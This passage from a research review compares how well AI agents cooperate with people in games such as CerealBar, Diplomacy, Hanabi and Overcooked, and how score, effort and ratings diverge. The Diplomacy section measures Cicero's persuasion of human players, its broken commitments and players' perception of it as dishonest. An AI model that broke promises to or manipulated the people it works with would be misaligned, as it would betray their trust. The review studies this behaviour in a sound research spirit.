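The result depended strongly on which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the team beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

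| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the AI systems they examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

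Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in an automated update that covers generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so for most of them we can't tell whether the team did better than the AI would have by itself. Teams did better when the partners handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that this link may not be causal.

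Not every study finds the average loss. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made inventory decisions with advice from a language model and a standard optimisation program. They did about 10% better than the better of two pairs, a person with the program and the language model with the program.

These averages don't transfer directly to live games. Someone who gets bad advice about a bird can ignore it and lose only a few seconds, but a robot that puts a cup in the wrong room makes more work. This may partly explain why PARTNR's robots slowed people down on the validation tasks, even though AI helped people in the average experiment.

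## High scores without good cooperation: Diplomacy and Hanabi

One agent in this section negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, and the others exchange hints with a partner in the card game Hanabi. These agents don't take orders, but they are useful cases because researchers measured their scores and cooperation separately, and agents with good scores were not always good partners.

### Cicero's results in Diplomacy

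In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises. The seven sides start out roughly equal, and units can support another player's attack, so a player without allies has little chance of getting ahead. But players win individually, and most alliances eventually break down.

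*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent built by Meta. Cicero's planning program uses the map and the conversations so far to predict the other players' moves and choose its own. A language model turns the plan into messages. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model writes a message requesting Italy's support.

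Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know a program was playing. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The opponents' 12.4% average follows from Cicero's own score. If the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, Cicero's 25.8% leaves 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. A player exactly as good as the rest would average 14.3%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times that, which is still a strong result.

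In CerealBar, the partners share one score, but in Diplomacy the 25.8% is Cicero's score alone and doesn't show whether its allies benefited too. Bakhtin and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Cicero was effective at cooperating with people. They pointed out that no message during the games suggested that a player had recognised it as a program. They also printed two conversations in which Cicero coordinated with an ally and changed another player's mind, but these came from test games that they played against Cicero themselves. They acknowledged that Cicero evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn, not on a relationship over the whole game.

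### Separating strategy from conversation

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, first examined how much Cicero's messages help it win. They ran 180 games with a copy of Cicero in every seat. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those three had full use of language in 60 games, could send only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the other 60.

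The best language condition gave a copy only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia gave it 2.8 more.

This shows that Cicero can play well against itself without meaningful conversation, but conversation may still matter with people. One copy can presumably predict another's moves fairly well in silence, while a person may have plans that only a conversation would reveal. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to have people play against a version limited to messages about moves. That would be a better experiment, although the five to ten games they had in mind could detect only a very large effect.

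People played 24 games against the full version of Cicero. Each game had two to four people from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The people knew in advance that they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so Cicero would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It was clearly stronger than the people, winning from 20% of its seats while they won from at most 6% of theirs. It also finished with more supply centres on average than they did when playing each of the seven countries.

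### Persuasion, promises and lies

To measure the effect of messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded what each player intended to do before the negotiations began. People typed in their planned moves, and the researchers logged Cicero's. A trained program then extracted the moves that players mentioned in their messages. If P is a player's initial plan, F is the same player's final orders and a is a move, the definitions are:

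- Successful persuasion: someone suggests a to the player, a is not in P, and a is in F.
- Broken commitment: the player promises to do a, and a is not in F.

Suppose England asks Germany to move to Sweden. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden instead, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees and then attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
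|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. About 8% of messages contained a persuasion attempt, which implies roughly 180 attempts by people on other people and 560 by Cicero on people. With those counts, and if the attempts are independent, the difference in success rate of 10 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 17 points.

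But Cicero also sent more messages, about 205 per seat in each game, while people sent 107. By a rough estimate, it changed each human opponent's moves 0.2 times per game, compared with 0.3 times for a person. Cicero's disadvantage is therefore smaller per opponent than per attempt.

The figures on broken commitments are less reliable. Experts checked a sample and found that only about half of the cases the program flagged were real. The program also compared only moves, so it missed false promises of an alliance, which people often made.

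Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of the messages from other people, even though Cicero apparently broke fewer promises. The players were bad at detecting lies in general. Recipients spotted only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other, and marking 7.1% of the messages at random would have caught about three.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divided both counts by the total number of messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people, a ratio of about 2.7 rather than six.

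In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to do so with other players. Only 17% agreed that the AI players had communicated transparently, compared with 45% for the human players.

### A defence of Cicero

Cicero's defenders could reply that these games measured how people treat a player they know is a program. Players soon learned to recognise Cicero. Their F-score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed programs and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Someone who recognises Cicero may reject a sensible suggestion, or lie because a program seems unlikely to hold a grudge. Players in the original league hadn't been warned about a program, so Cicero might have persuaded them more often.

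The defenders could also object to using persuasion and deception as measures. Both help a player win at Diplomacy, but a good ally doesn't need to be good at either, and most people would want an ally who keeps promises. If Cicero proposes a joint attack that its ally was already planning, the agreement may be useful to both, but it doesn't count as persuasion.

Cicero was honest partly by design. Its planner gave the language model the moves Cicero intended to make that turn. However, the planner updated those moves after every message, so Cicero could make a sincere promise and have a different plan a few minutes later.

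This is a good answer to the suspicion that Cicero was dishonest, but a weaker one to the complaint that it built poor alliances. A planner that ignores long-term relationships has no reason to make a small sacrifice now for an ally's trust later. In about half of the survey responses, players reported difficulty making plans with Cicero, and they could be right despite its victories.

### Hanabi's restricted hints

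In Hanabi, all the players share one score, so nobody can do well at a partner's expense. In the two-player version, the partners build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each correctly placed card earns a point, for a maximum of 25.

Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint, which identifies all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The pair starts with eight hints and regains one by discarding a card. The game ends early if the players play three cards out of order.

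Because hints are scarce, experienced players use them to convey more than their literal content. Pointing out a newly drawn card can mean "play this now", even if the partner knows only its colour. This works only if both players understand the convention. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop private conventions that a person cannot guess.

The available human baseline for Hanabi is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) cites an average of 17 points for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. But *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) warns that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. These unfinished games could make a website's average too high or too low, depending on how the site treats them.

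### Similar scores, different opinions

In 2021, an experiment compared two agents as partners for the same 29 people. SmartBot follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions, and Other-Play is a neural network trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which, and the order varied.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable and the better player. They had no clear preference only on the question about mental effort.

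The scores may have differed slightly even though the difference wasn't significant. If the standard deviation were 5 points, for example, 87 games per agent would give a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either side of the measured difference. But a difference of a point or so would hardly explain such one-sided opinions.

Agents can play very differently and still get the same score. In Hanabi, an agent that ignores several hints may earn as many points as one that acts on them, but the first agent makes moves that the person can't follow and is much harder to plan with.

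This is close to what some participants described. One complained that Other-Play threw away a card after being given information about it, and after several ignored hints no longer saw the point of trying to work with it. Some reported low mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up on cooperating.

Experienced players rated Other-Play especially badly. Experience was significantly related to score only in games with SmartBot, so their knowledge of Hanabi seems to have helped them little with Other-Play. That is a reasonable ground for rating a partner badly, even if the average score is the same.

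### A larger experiment with a different result

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested these two agents and six others with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated the teamwork after each set.

This time, participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, perhaps because fewer of them were experienced players. Most of the 2021 group considered themselves experienced, while only 93 of the 241 participants in the new study rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher on a seven-point scale. If mainly experts dislike Other-Play, a group with many beginners would show a weaker preference for SmartBot.

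People gave some of their highest ratings to the Off-Belief agents, neural networks whose training starts from the literal information in the game instead of from private conventions. So people didn't dislike learned agents in general, either.

Across individual players, the correlation between game score and teamwork rating was 0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random. A correlation of 0.20 means differences in score account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlation is low partly because both measures are noisy, since scores depend on the deal and some people rate more strictly than others.

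Each agent's average score and average rating agreed better. The Off-Belief agents scored higher with people than Other-Play did, and people also rated them higher. Results with program partners and results with people differed more strikingly. Other-Play and a related agent, Any-Play, scored highest with unfamiliar programs, so a developer relying on those tests would have chosen them. But people gave both agents low ratings, and both scored lower with people than the Off-Belief agents did.

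Participants could also press a button when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% were for a card the agent should have known it couldn't place. These complaints were about real errors, since such a move uses up one of the pair's permitted mistakes and gains nothing.

Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a card known to be playable 1 percentage point more often goes with a 9-point drop in the rating, whose maximum is 35. This estimate is an extrapolation, because even the worst of the non-random agents made this mistake on only about 0.5% of its turns. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

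### When a player's dislike should count

Players' ratings of an AI teammate partly reflect whether they won. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), players who won rated their trust in their AI teammate at 3.36 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.44 for those who didn't. If one agent wins more often than another, its higher ratings may add little information beyond the scores. A difference in winning can't explain the preference for SmartBot in the 2021 study, though, because the scores were similar.

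Ratings can at least distinguish between partners consistently. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the person's cooperativeness at 4.1, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the learned agent's at 2.4.

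The students' answers to the 14 questions were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The questions therefore measure much the same thing, possibly a general impression of the partner. The ratings correlated strongly with how competent the partner seemed (0.67 to 0.84). The students also learned whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire, which may have affected the comparison between people and agents but is less likely to explain the large difference between the two agents.

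One way to separate dislike from disappointment about a low score is to fit a simple model:

rating = a + b × score + c × agent

Here "agent" is 0 for one agent and 1 for the other, so c is the difference in ratings between the two agents in games with the same score. If c is close to zero, the ratings add little information to the scores. If c is large, people are responding to something other than the score, which the researcher has to identify.

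A player's dislike should count against an agent if it comes from something a better partner would avoid, such as ignoring hints. It should also count if it changes how people behave. Someone who stops giving hints, or wouldn't play with the agent again, benefits less from it than its average score suggests. A short experiment can easily miss this effect, because participants have agreed to finish the session and are paid for it.

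Players' dislike of an agent is weaker evidence against it when the dislike comes from a false belief, as when Diplomacy players suspected Cicero of lying. Players may also dislike a move that looks foolish but turns out to be brilliant. In such cases, the agent might need to explain itself better rather than play differently. But developers can't ignore the dislike, because users who wrongly distrust an agent will cooperate with it less.

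Scores and players' opinions often agree. CerealBar leaders scored badly with the 2019 agent and found it frustrating. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) recruited 119 participants, and the agent with the highest team score also received better ratings for trust and fluency than one of its two competitors.

There is less evidence about language-model teammates. *CollabBench* notes that most game-based tests of these models report only scores or success rates, and that studies with user surveys lack systematic criteria. Its own small test with people measured both scores and players' opinions, and the two diverged as they did in Hanabi. Players considered the version trained for speed efficient but cold.

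*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) separates teamwork from ability in another way. Each language model first attempts a task alone, with access to all the facts, and only the tasks it passes count towards its teamwork score. This makes it less likely that a model will get a low teamwork score just because the task was too hard. The model then works with a scripted teammate. In tasks that involve a conflict, for example, it gets 1 point for meeting all the criteria, including reaching the best possible agreement, half a point for holding firm without full success, and nothing for giving in. But a scripted teammate can't get frustrated or refuse to play again, so the benchmark can't test whether people would want to work with the models that score best.

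## What a score gap can and cannot show

A person led the agent in CerealBar, an AI gave the instructions in InteractiveWorld, and nobody led in PARTNR. These and other differences affect what each comparison can show:

| Case | Who instructs | Can the person react? | Measure | Baseline | What the person knew about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerealBar, recorded | Person in a saved game | No | Correct cards, points | Replayed human actions | No live partner |
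| CerealBar, live | Person | Yes | Points per game | Human followers | Human or agent, but agents were easy to recognise |
| CB2 | Person | Yes | Points per game | Human followers | Human or agent, but leaders could often tell |
| CerealBar, retraining | Person | Yes | Instructions carried out | The first agent, back in play | An agent, but not which one |
| Playhouse, live | Person | Yes | Success rate (human judges) | Human followers | Unclear |
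| Playhouse, test suite | Person in a saved game | No | Success rate (human judges) | Ordinary annotators and experts | No live partner |
| InteractiveWorld | AI | A simulated person, who must obey | Tasks passed | None for the AI's role | No live partner in the main test |
| PARTNR | Nobody | Yes | Steps to finish | One person alone, two people | Unclear |
| Maze | AI, but the person may ignore it | Yes | Turns to the target | AI alone | An AI |
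| Diplomacy | Nobody, players negotiate | Yes | The agent's own score | Average opponent | Nothing in the league, an AI in later games |
| Hanabi (2021) | Nobody, partners give hints | Yes | Team score, ratings | Another agent | An agent, but not which one |

CB2 has the cleanest measurement of a score gap, because Sharf and colleagues randomly paired live leaders with either a human follower or the agent. It is unclear whether the 2019 CerealBar test also assigned followers randomly. But even the CB2 gap of about 3.5 points has several possible causes.

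### Instructions for humans and instructions for agents

An agent may score less because it carries out instructions badly, or because the leader expects mistakes and asks for less. Separating these causes takes four combinations:

| | Human follower | Agent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a human | Live games between people | Recorded tests |
| Instructions for an agent | Missing | Live games with the agent |

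In the CerealBar comparison, no human followers carried out the instructions that leaders had written to the agent. Two invented examples show why this matters. Every game has the same number of turns, and the numbers are average points:

| Instructions for | Follower | Example 1: weak execution | Example 2: simpler requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | Human | 12 | 12 |
| A human | Agent | 4 | 4 |
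| An agent | Agent | 6 | 6 |
| An agent | Human | 11 | 7 |

The gap between live human pairs and live games with the agent is 6 points in both examples. If V(w, f) is the average score with instructions written for w and follower f, then

gap = [V(human, human) − V(agent, human)] + [V(agent, human) − V(agent, agent)]

The first bracket is the loss that simpler requests cause even when a human follows them. The second is the agent's further loss on those same requests. In example 1, simpler requests account for 1 point and weak execution for 5. In example 2, simpler requests account for 5 points and weak execution for 1. The first three rows are the same in both examples, so no analysis of those rows could tell the examples apart.

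A developer would want to know which example applies. An agent that carried out simple requests as well as a person would gain 5 points in example 1 but only 1 in example 2, where any further gain would require leaders to ask for more.

Even so, the leaders in example 2 have good reason to simplify, because the agent scores 6 points with simpler instructions and only 4 with instructions meant for a human. If it could score 9 with instructions meant for a human, the leaders would be too cautious, and just telling them what the agent can do might raise the score.

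The split also depends on the order of the comparison. Starting from human pairs, changing the follower first lowers the score by 8 points, and simplifying the instructions then raises it by 2. Both calculations are correct; they differ because the effect of simpler instructions depends on who receives them.

A normal live game can't show how well people would follow the instructions given to the agent, because a leader who sees a capable human follower will soon start asking for more. Researchers could instead take instructions from live games with the agent, restore the position before each one, and have people carry them out. People wouldn't get all of them right. When Suhr and Artzi examined the remaining cases in which their agent had missed a card, they attributed more than a third to poorly written instructions.

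Another option is to have a human secretly take over from the agent mid-game. The leader would write the next few instructions with the agent in mind, but could still react to what the follower did. The experiment would have to use only the instructions written before the leader noticed the improvement.

### Why the CerealBar scores don't fit

Entering the real CerealBar scores in the four-way table could misleadingly suggest that simpler instructions raised the agent's score tenfold. Live human pairs scored 12.7, while the agent scored 0.62 on recordings and 6.2 in live games.

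But the live scores also depend on the leaders' corrections, the cards they collected themselves and the extra turns, so the difference isn't due to wording alone.

Success per instruction would be a better measure for the table, since it doesn't count the leader's own cards. Suhr and colleagues measured it on recordings but not in their live games. Suhr and Artzi measured it in live games, but with a different agent and human judges, so their figures don't belong in the same table either.

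A complete experiment would also vary whether the leader can correct mistakes and whether the leader can collect cards. That would raise the number of combinations from four to sixteen, which is probably too many for one study. A smaller study could prevent leaders from collecting cards in half of the games to find out how much of the score depends on their own work.

### What random assignment establishes

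In CB2, replacing a human follower with the agent lowered the average team score by about 3.5 points. Random assignment supports this causal claim. The effect includes everything that changed with the follower, such as the agent's mistakes, the leader's caution and any reaction to playing with a program.

A score gap applies to the players tested, with their level of practice, under the rules used. Rules that seem unimportant can change the gap a lot. In CerealBar, for example, the follower's turn ends after 15 seconds even if it has steps left. A language model that needed five seconds per step would use only three of its ten steps. With a one-minute limit, it could use all ten, and the gap would shrink without any improvement in the model.

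| Conclusion | Does a randomised score gap support it? |
|---|---|
| Using the agent instead of a human lowered the average team score in this study | Yes |
| The agent lowered the score for every leader | No. This needs repeated games with both followers for each leader |
| The agent misunderstood the instructions | No. This needs the same instructions with both followers |
| Leaders worked harder with the agent | No. This needs a measure of effort |
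| Leaders would have done better alone | No. This needs a solo baseline |
| Other people, or the same people after more practice, would have the same gap | No. This needs new games with those people |
| The agent is half as good as a human | No. The ratio depends on the scoring rule and on which humans play |

The first conclusion may be enough for someone choosing between human followers and the agent for the same game and leaders, but a developer trying to improve the agent also needs some of the other conclusions.

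### Counting effort as well as success

Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Sharing the Cost of Success*, designed a game whose score includes the players' effort. A guide knows which puzzle piece on a board is the target, but can only talk. A follower can move around the board and take a piece, but can't talk. Each action has a cost:

| Guide's action | Cost | Follower's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
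| Stay silent | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Confirm or reject the follower's choice | 1 | Move one space | 2 |
| Give a direction, such as "go left" | 2 | Take a piece | 3 |
| Describe the piece, such as "take the green W" | 3 | | |

The score converts both time and effort with the same function, where x is the number of steps or the total effort and T is the maximum number of steps:

S(x) = 1 − 0.9 × x / T

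game score = ½ × [S(steps) + ½ × (S(guide's effort) + S(follower's effort))] + outcome

The outcome is +1 for taking the right piece and −1 otherwise.

Suppose T is 30, as on the smallest board, and the follower makes five moves and then takes the right piece, for an effort of 13. If the guide gives a direction at every step, the guide has an effort of 12 and the game score is 1.72. If the guide describes the piece once, confirms once and otherwise stays silent, the guide has an effort of 4 and the game score is 1.78. The second guide does a third of the work, but the score hardly rises because success counts for much more than effort. Anyone who cares about effort should therefore also look at it separately.

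All the players in the experiments were programs. On the smallest board, a rule-based guide and a trained guide both had a 100% success rate with the same rule-based follower. The trained guide gave directions at almost every step. The two players' average effort per step was 1.51 with the trained guide and 1.36 with the rule-based one.

Sadler and colleagues conclude that the trained guide's strategy doesn't achieve the least joint effort. But its games were shorter, averaging 5.2 steps compared with 7.2 for the rule-based guide. Judging from the published averages, the pair spent roughly 8 to 9 units of effort per game with the trained guide and 9.5 to 10 with the rule-based one. Effort per game seems the more sensible measure for someone who just wants to finish the task, and the trained guide did slightly better on it. On the largest board, however, the trained guide required more effort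 both per step and per game, and it succeeded less often.

The effort values assigned to actions are also assumptions. Sadler and colleagues based the categories on transcripts of people playing a similar game, but didn't measure how tiring each action was. A person might find it easier to type "left" six times than to work out one precise description. For a live game like CB2, it may be better to report effort alongside the score than to combine them with uncertain weights. CB2 leaders, for example, wrote about 50% more per point with the agent than with a human follower.

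In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) measured effort in ordinary work with language models, such as planning a trip or making a chart. Their measure adds the number of tokens the user writes to half the number the AI writes, since reading is usually faster than writing. Among travel plans in the highest quality group, the total ranged from 854 to 60,324, a ratio of about 70. These are the two most extreme sessions, so the typical difference must be much smaller, but both would count equally in a success rate.

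Longer sessions tended to produce better summaries of related research but worse charts. The correlation between cost and quality was 0.55 for the summaries and −0.48 for the charts.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for counting effort. Among sessions of similar quality, users in one data set were somewhat less satisfied when the session took more effort (a correlation of −0.24). In the chart task, however, users were more confident in their result when it took more effort (0.41). A leader who worked hard to rescue a game might likewise be proud of the score and rate the game well.

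### Repairs and the division of labour

In CerealBar and CB2, researchers can count repairs such as deselected cards, cancelled instructions and repeated requests, which helps show where the effort went. A low count can mislead, because a leader who has given up on the follower also stops correcting it. Suhr and Artzi asked leaders to use the reboot button sparingly, so their reboot rate misses many smaller mistakes. Researchers might learn more by measuring how many turns a pair needs to recover after a mistake, including any steps the leader takes to fix it.

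Imai and colleagues found that users made an average of 0.83 repairs per session in the least productive quarter of sessions, compared with 0.22 in the most productive quarter. This comparison is partly circular, because long sessions are more likely to count as unproductive and also leave more room for repairs. The AI asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the most productive quarter and 27% in the least productive, but it averaged 1.81 of these questions per session in both. The percentages differ because the productive sessions were shorter, so they don't show that asking more questions would make a session productive. Imai and colleagues call for experiments to test whether early questions help.

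*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for humans and language-model agents working together, measures how the partners divide the work. It reports the human's share of the steps and how evenly the partners share the initiative. The second measure is an entropy. With the usual formula for two partners, an equal split gives 1 and a 90–10 split gives 0.47.

The best plan in the maze game could leave every move to one player, so an even split of the moves isn't necessarily a good one. Measures of this split are most useful for comparing the same leaders with human and agent followers. If the scores are close but the leader takes a much larger share of the steps with the agent than with a human, the leader is probably making up for the agent's weaknesses.

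### Labelled collaborative behaviour

In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of collaboration in transcripts of a two-player game. The players have to recolour four boxes to match four others, using flowers, moss and other coloured materials. One starts with an axe and the other with a pickaxe, so neither can finish alone. They can talk to each other, and the AI agents also have a private scratchpad.

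Language models then labelled five behaviours in the transcripts:

- Perspective-taking: considering what the partner knows or is able to do.
- Collaborator-aware planning: fitting a plan to what the partner is doing.
- Introspection: reflecting on one's own actions or decisions.
- Theory of mind: inferring beliefs, intentions or feelings that the partner hasn't expressed.
- Clarification: asking questions to reduce uncertainty.

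The agreement between these labels and one person's annotations ranged from fair to substantial.

The study included 77 sessions in which one of 27 people played with an agent, and 176 sessions in which two copies of the same model played together. The sessions between agents had these results:

| Model | Sessions | Completed | Average time | Labelled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 96 | 94 (97.9%) | 504 seconds | A balanced mix |
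| MiniMax-M2 | 54 | 52 (96.3%) | 510 seconds | Much less of every type except introspection |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26 | 13 (50%) | 1,395 seconds | The most clarification and collaborator-aware planning |

MiniMax-M2 nearly matched GLM-4.6 in success and speed, but Shaji and colleagues had the impression that it played selfishly, repeated its partner's work and shared tasks only when it had to. Qwen3-Coder tried to coordinate but did not keep track of which tools it had. The success rate would not have been a good guide to the amount of labelled behaviour, or vice versa.

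The labels also have weaknesses. The transcripts leave out routine movement, so an agent that quietly gets out of its partner's way receives no credit. The most common behaviour was introspection, which often meant only that an agent had used its scratchpad. Shaji and colleagues call the behaviours emergent, but they prompted the agents to announce their plans, respond to others and use the scratchpad, so some of the behaviour came from following instructions.

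The study also had no pairs of people, so there is no human baseline for how often these behaviours occur, and it ran no significance tests. Every person played with GLM-4.6, so MiniMax-M2's success with a copy of itself doesn't show how well it would do with a person, or whether anyone would want to play with it.

The participants' ratings of GLM-4.6 were mostly positive, including on whether they would play with an AI again. But each person had to play two sessions and could play up to three more, and if everyone played the required two, they chose to play only 23 of the 81 optional sessions. They may have stopped because they were short of time, and without human partners for comparison it is hard to say whether 23 is low.

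A live study could measure willingness to continue by offering each leader another game with either the same follower or a new one. The study would have to pay leaders the same amount regardless of score. With a bonus per point, as in CB2, leaders might choose the follower that earns them more money, even if they dislike playing with it.

### When equal scores hide different teamwork

Matching the human baseline also wouldn't show that an agent collaborated as well as a person. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who is Helping Whom?*, using the cooking game Overcooked without language instructions. They counted how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other puts it in the soup, that counts as one constructive interdependence, as long as the pair serves the soup and the onion doesn't just go back and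 forth.

In a kitchen where each cook could make soup alone, two copies of an agent called COLE scored 120, and so did two copies of another agent, HSP. But the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, and the HSP pair averaged 1.8.

Biswas and colleagues had 36 people, five of them in a pilot study, play with four agents. The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the kitchen where the cooks needed each other and 0.19 in the kitchen where they didn't. The agents failed to use about 40% of the opportunities that people created for them in the first kitchen and 70% to 98% in the second.

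Some of these opportunities were probably accidental, since a person may put an onion on the counter just to free their hands. Working separately isn't always a fault either, because two cooks who each make their own soup can be just as fast. It becomes a fault when a person keeps passing onions to a partner who ignores them, or has to do most of the cooking to keep the score up.

A CerealBar leader is less able to make up for a weak follower by doing more of the work, because the follower has twice as many steps per turn as the leader. If an agent and a human follower both averaged 10 points with the same leaders, the agent must have done a lot of useful work, though the leaders may still have found it more tiring to play with than the human.
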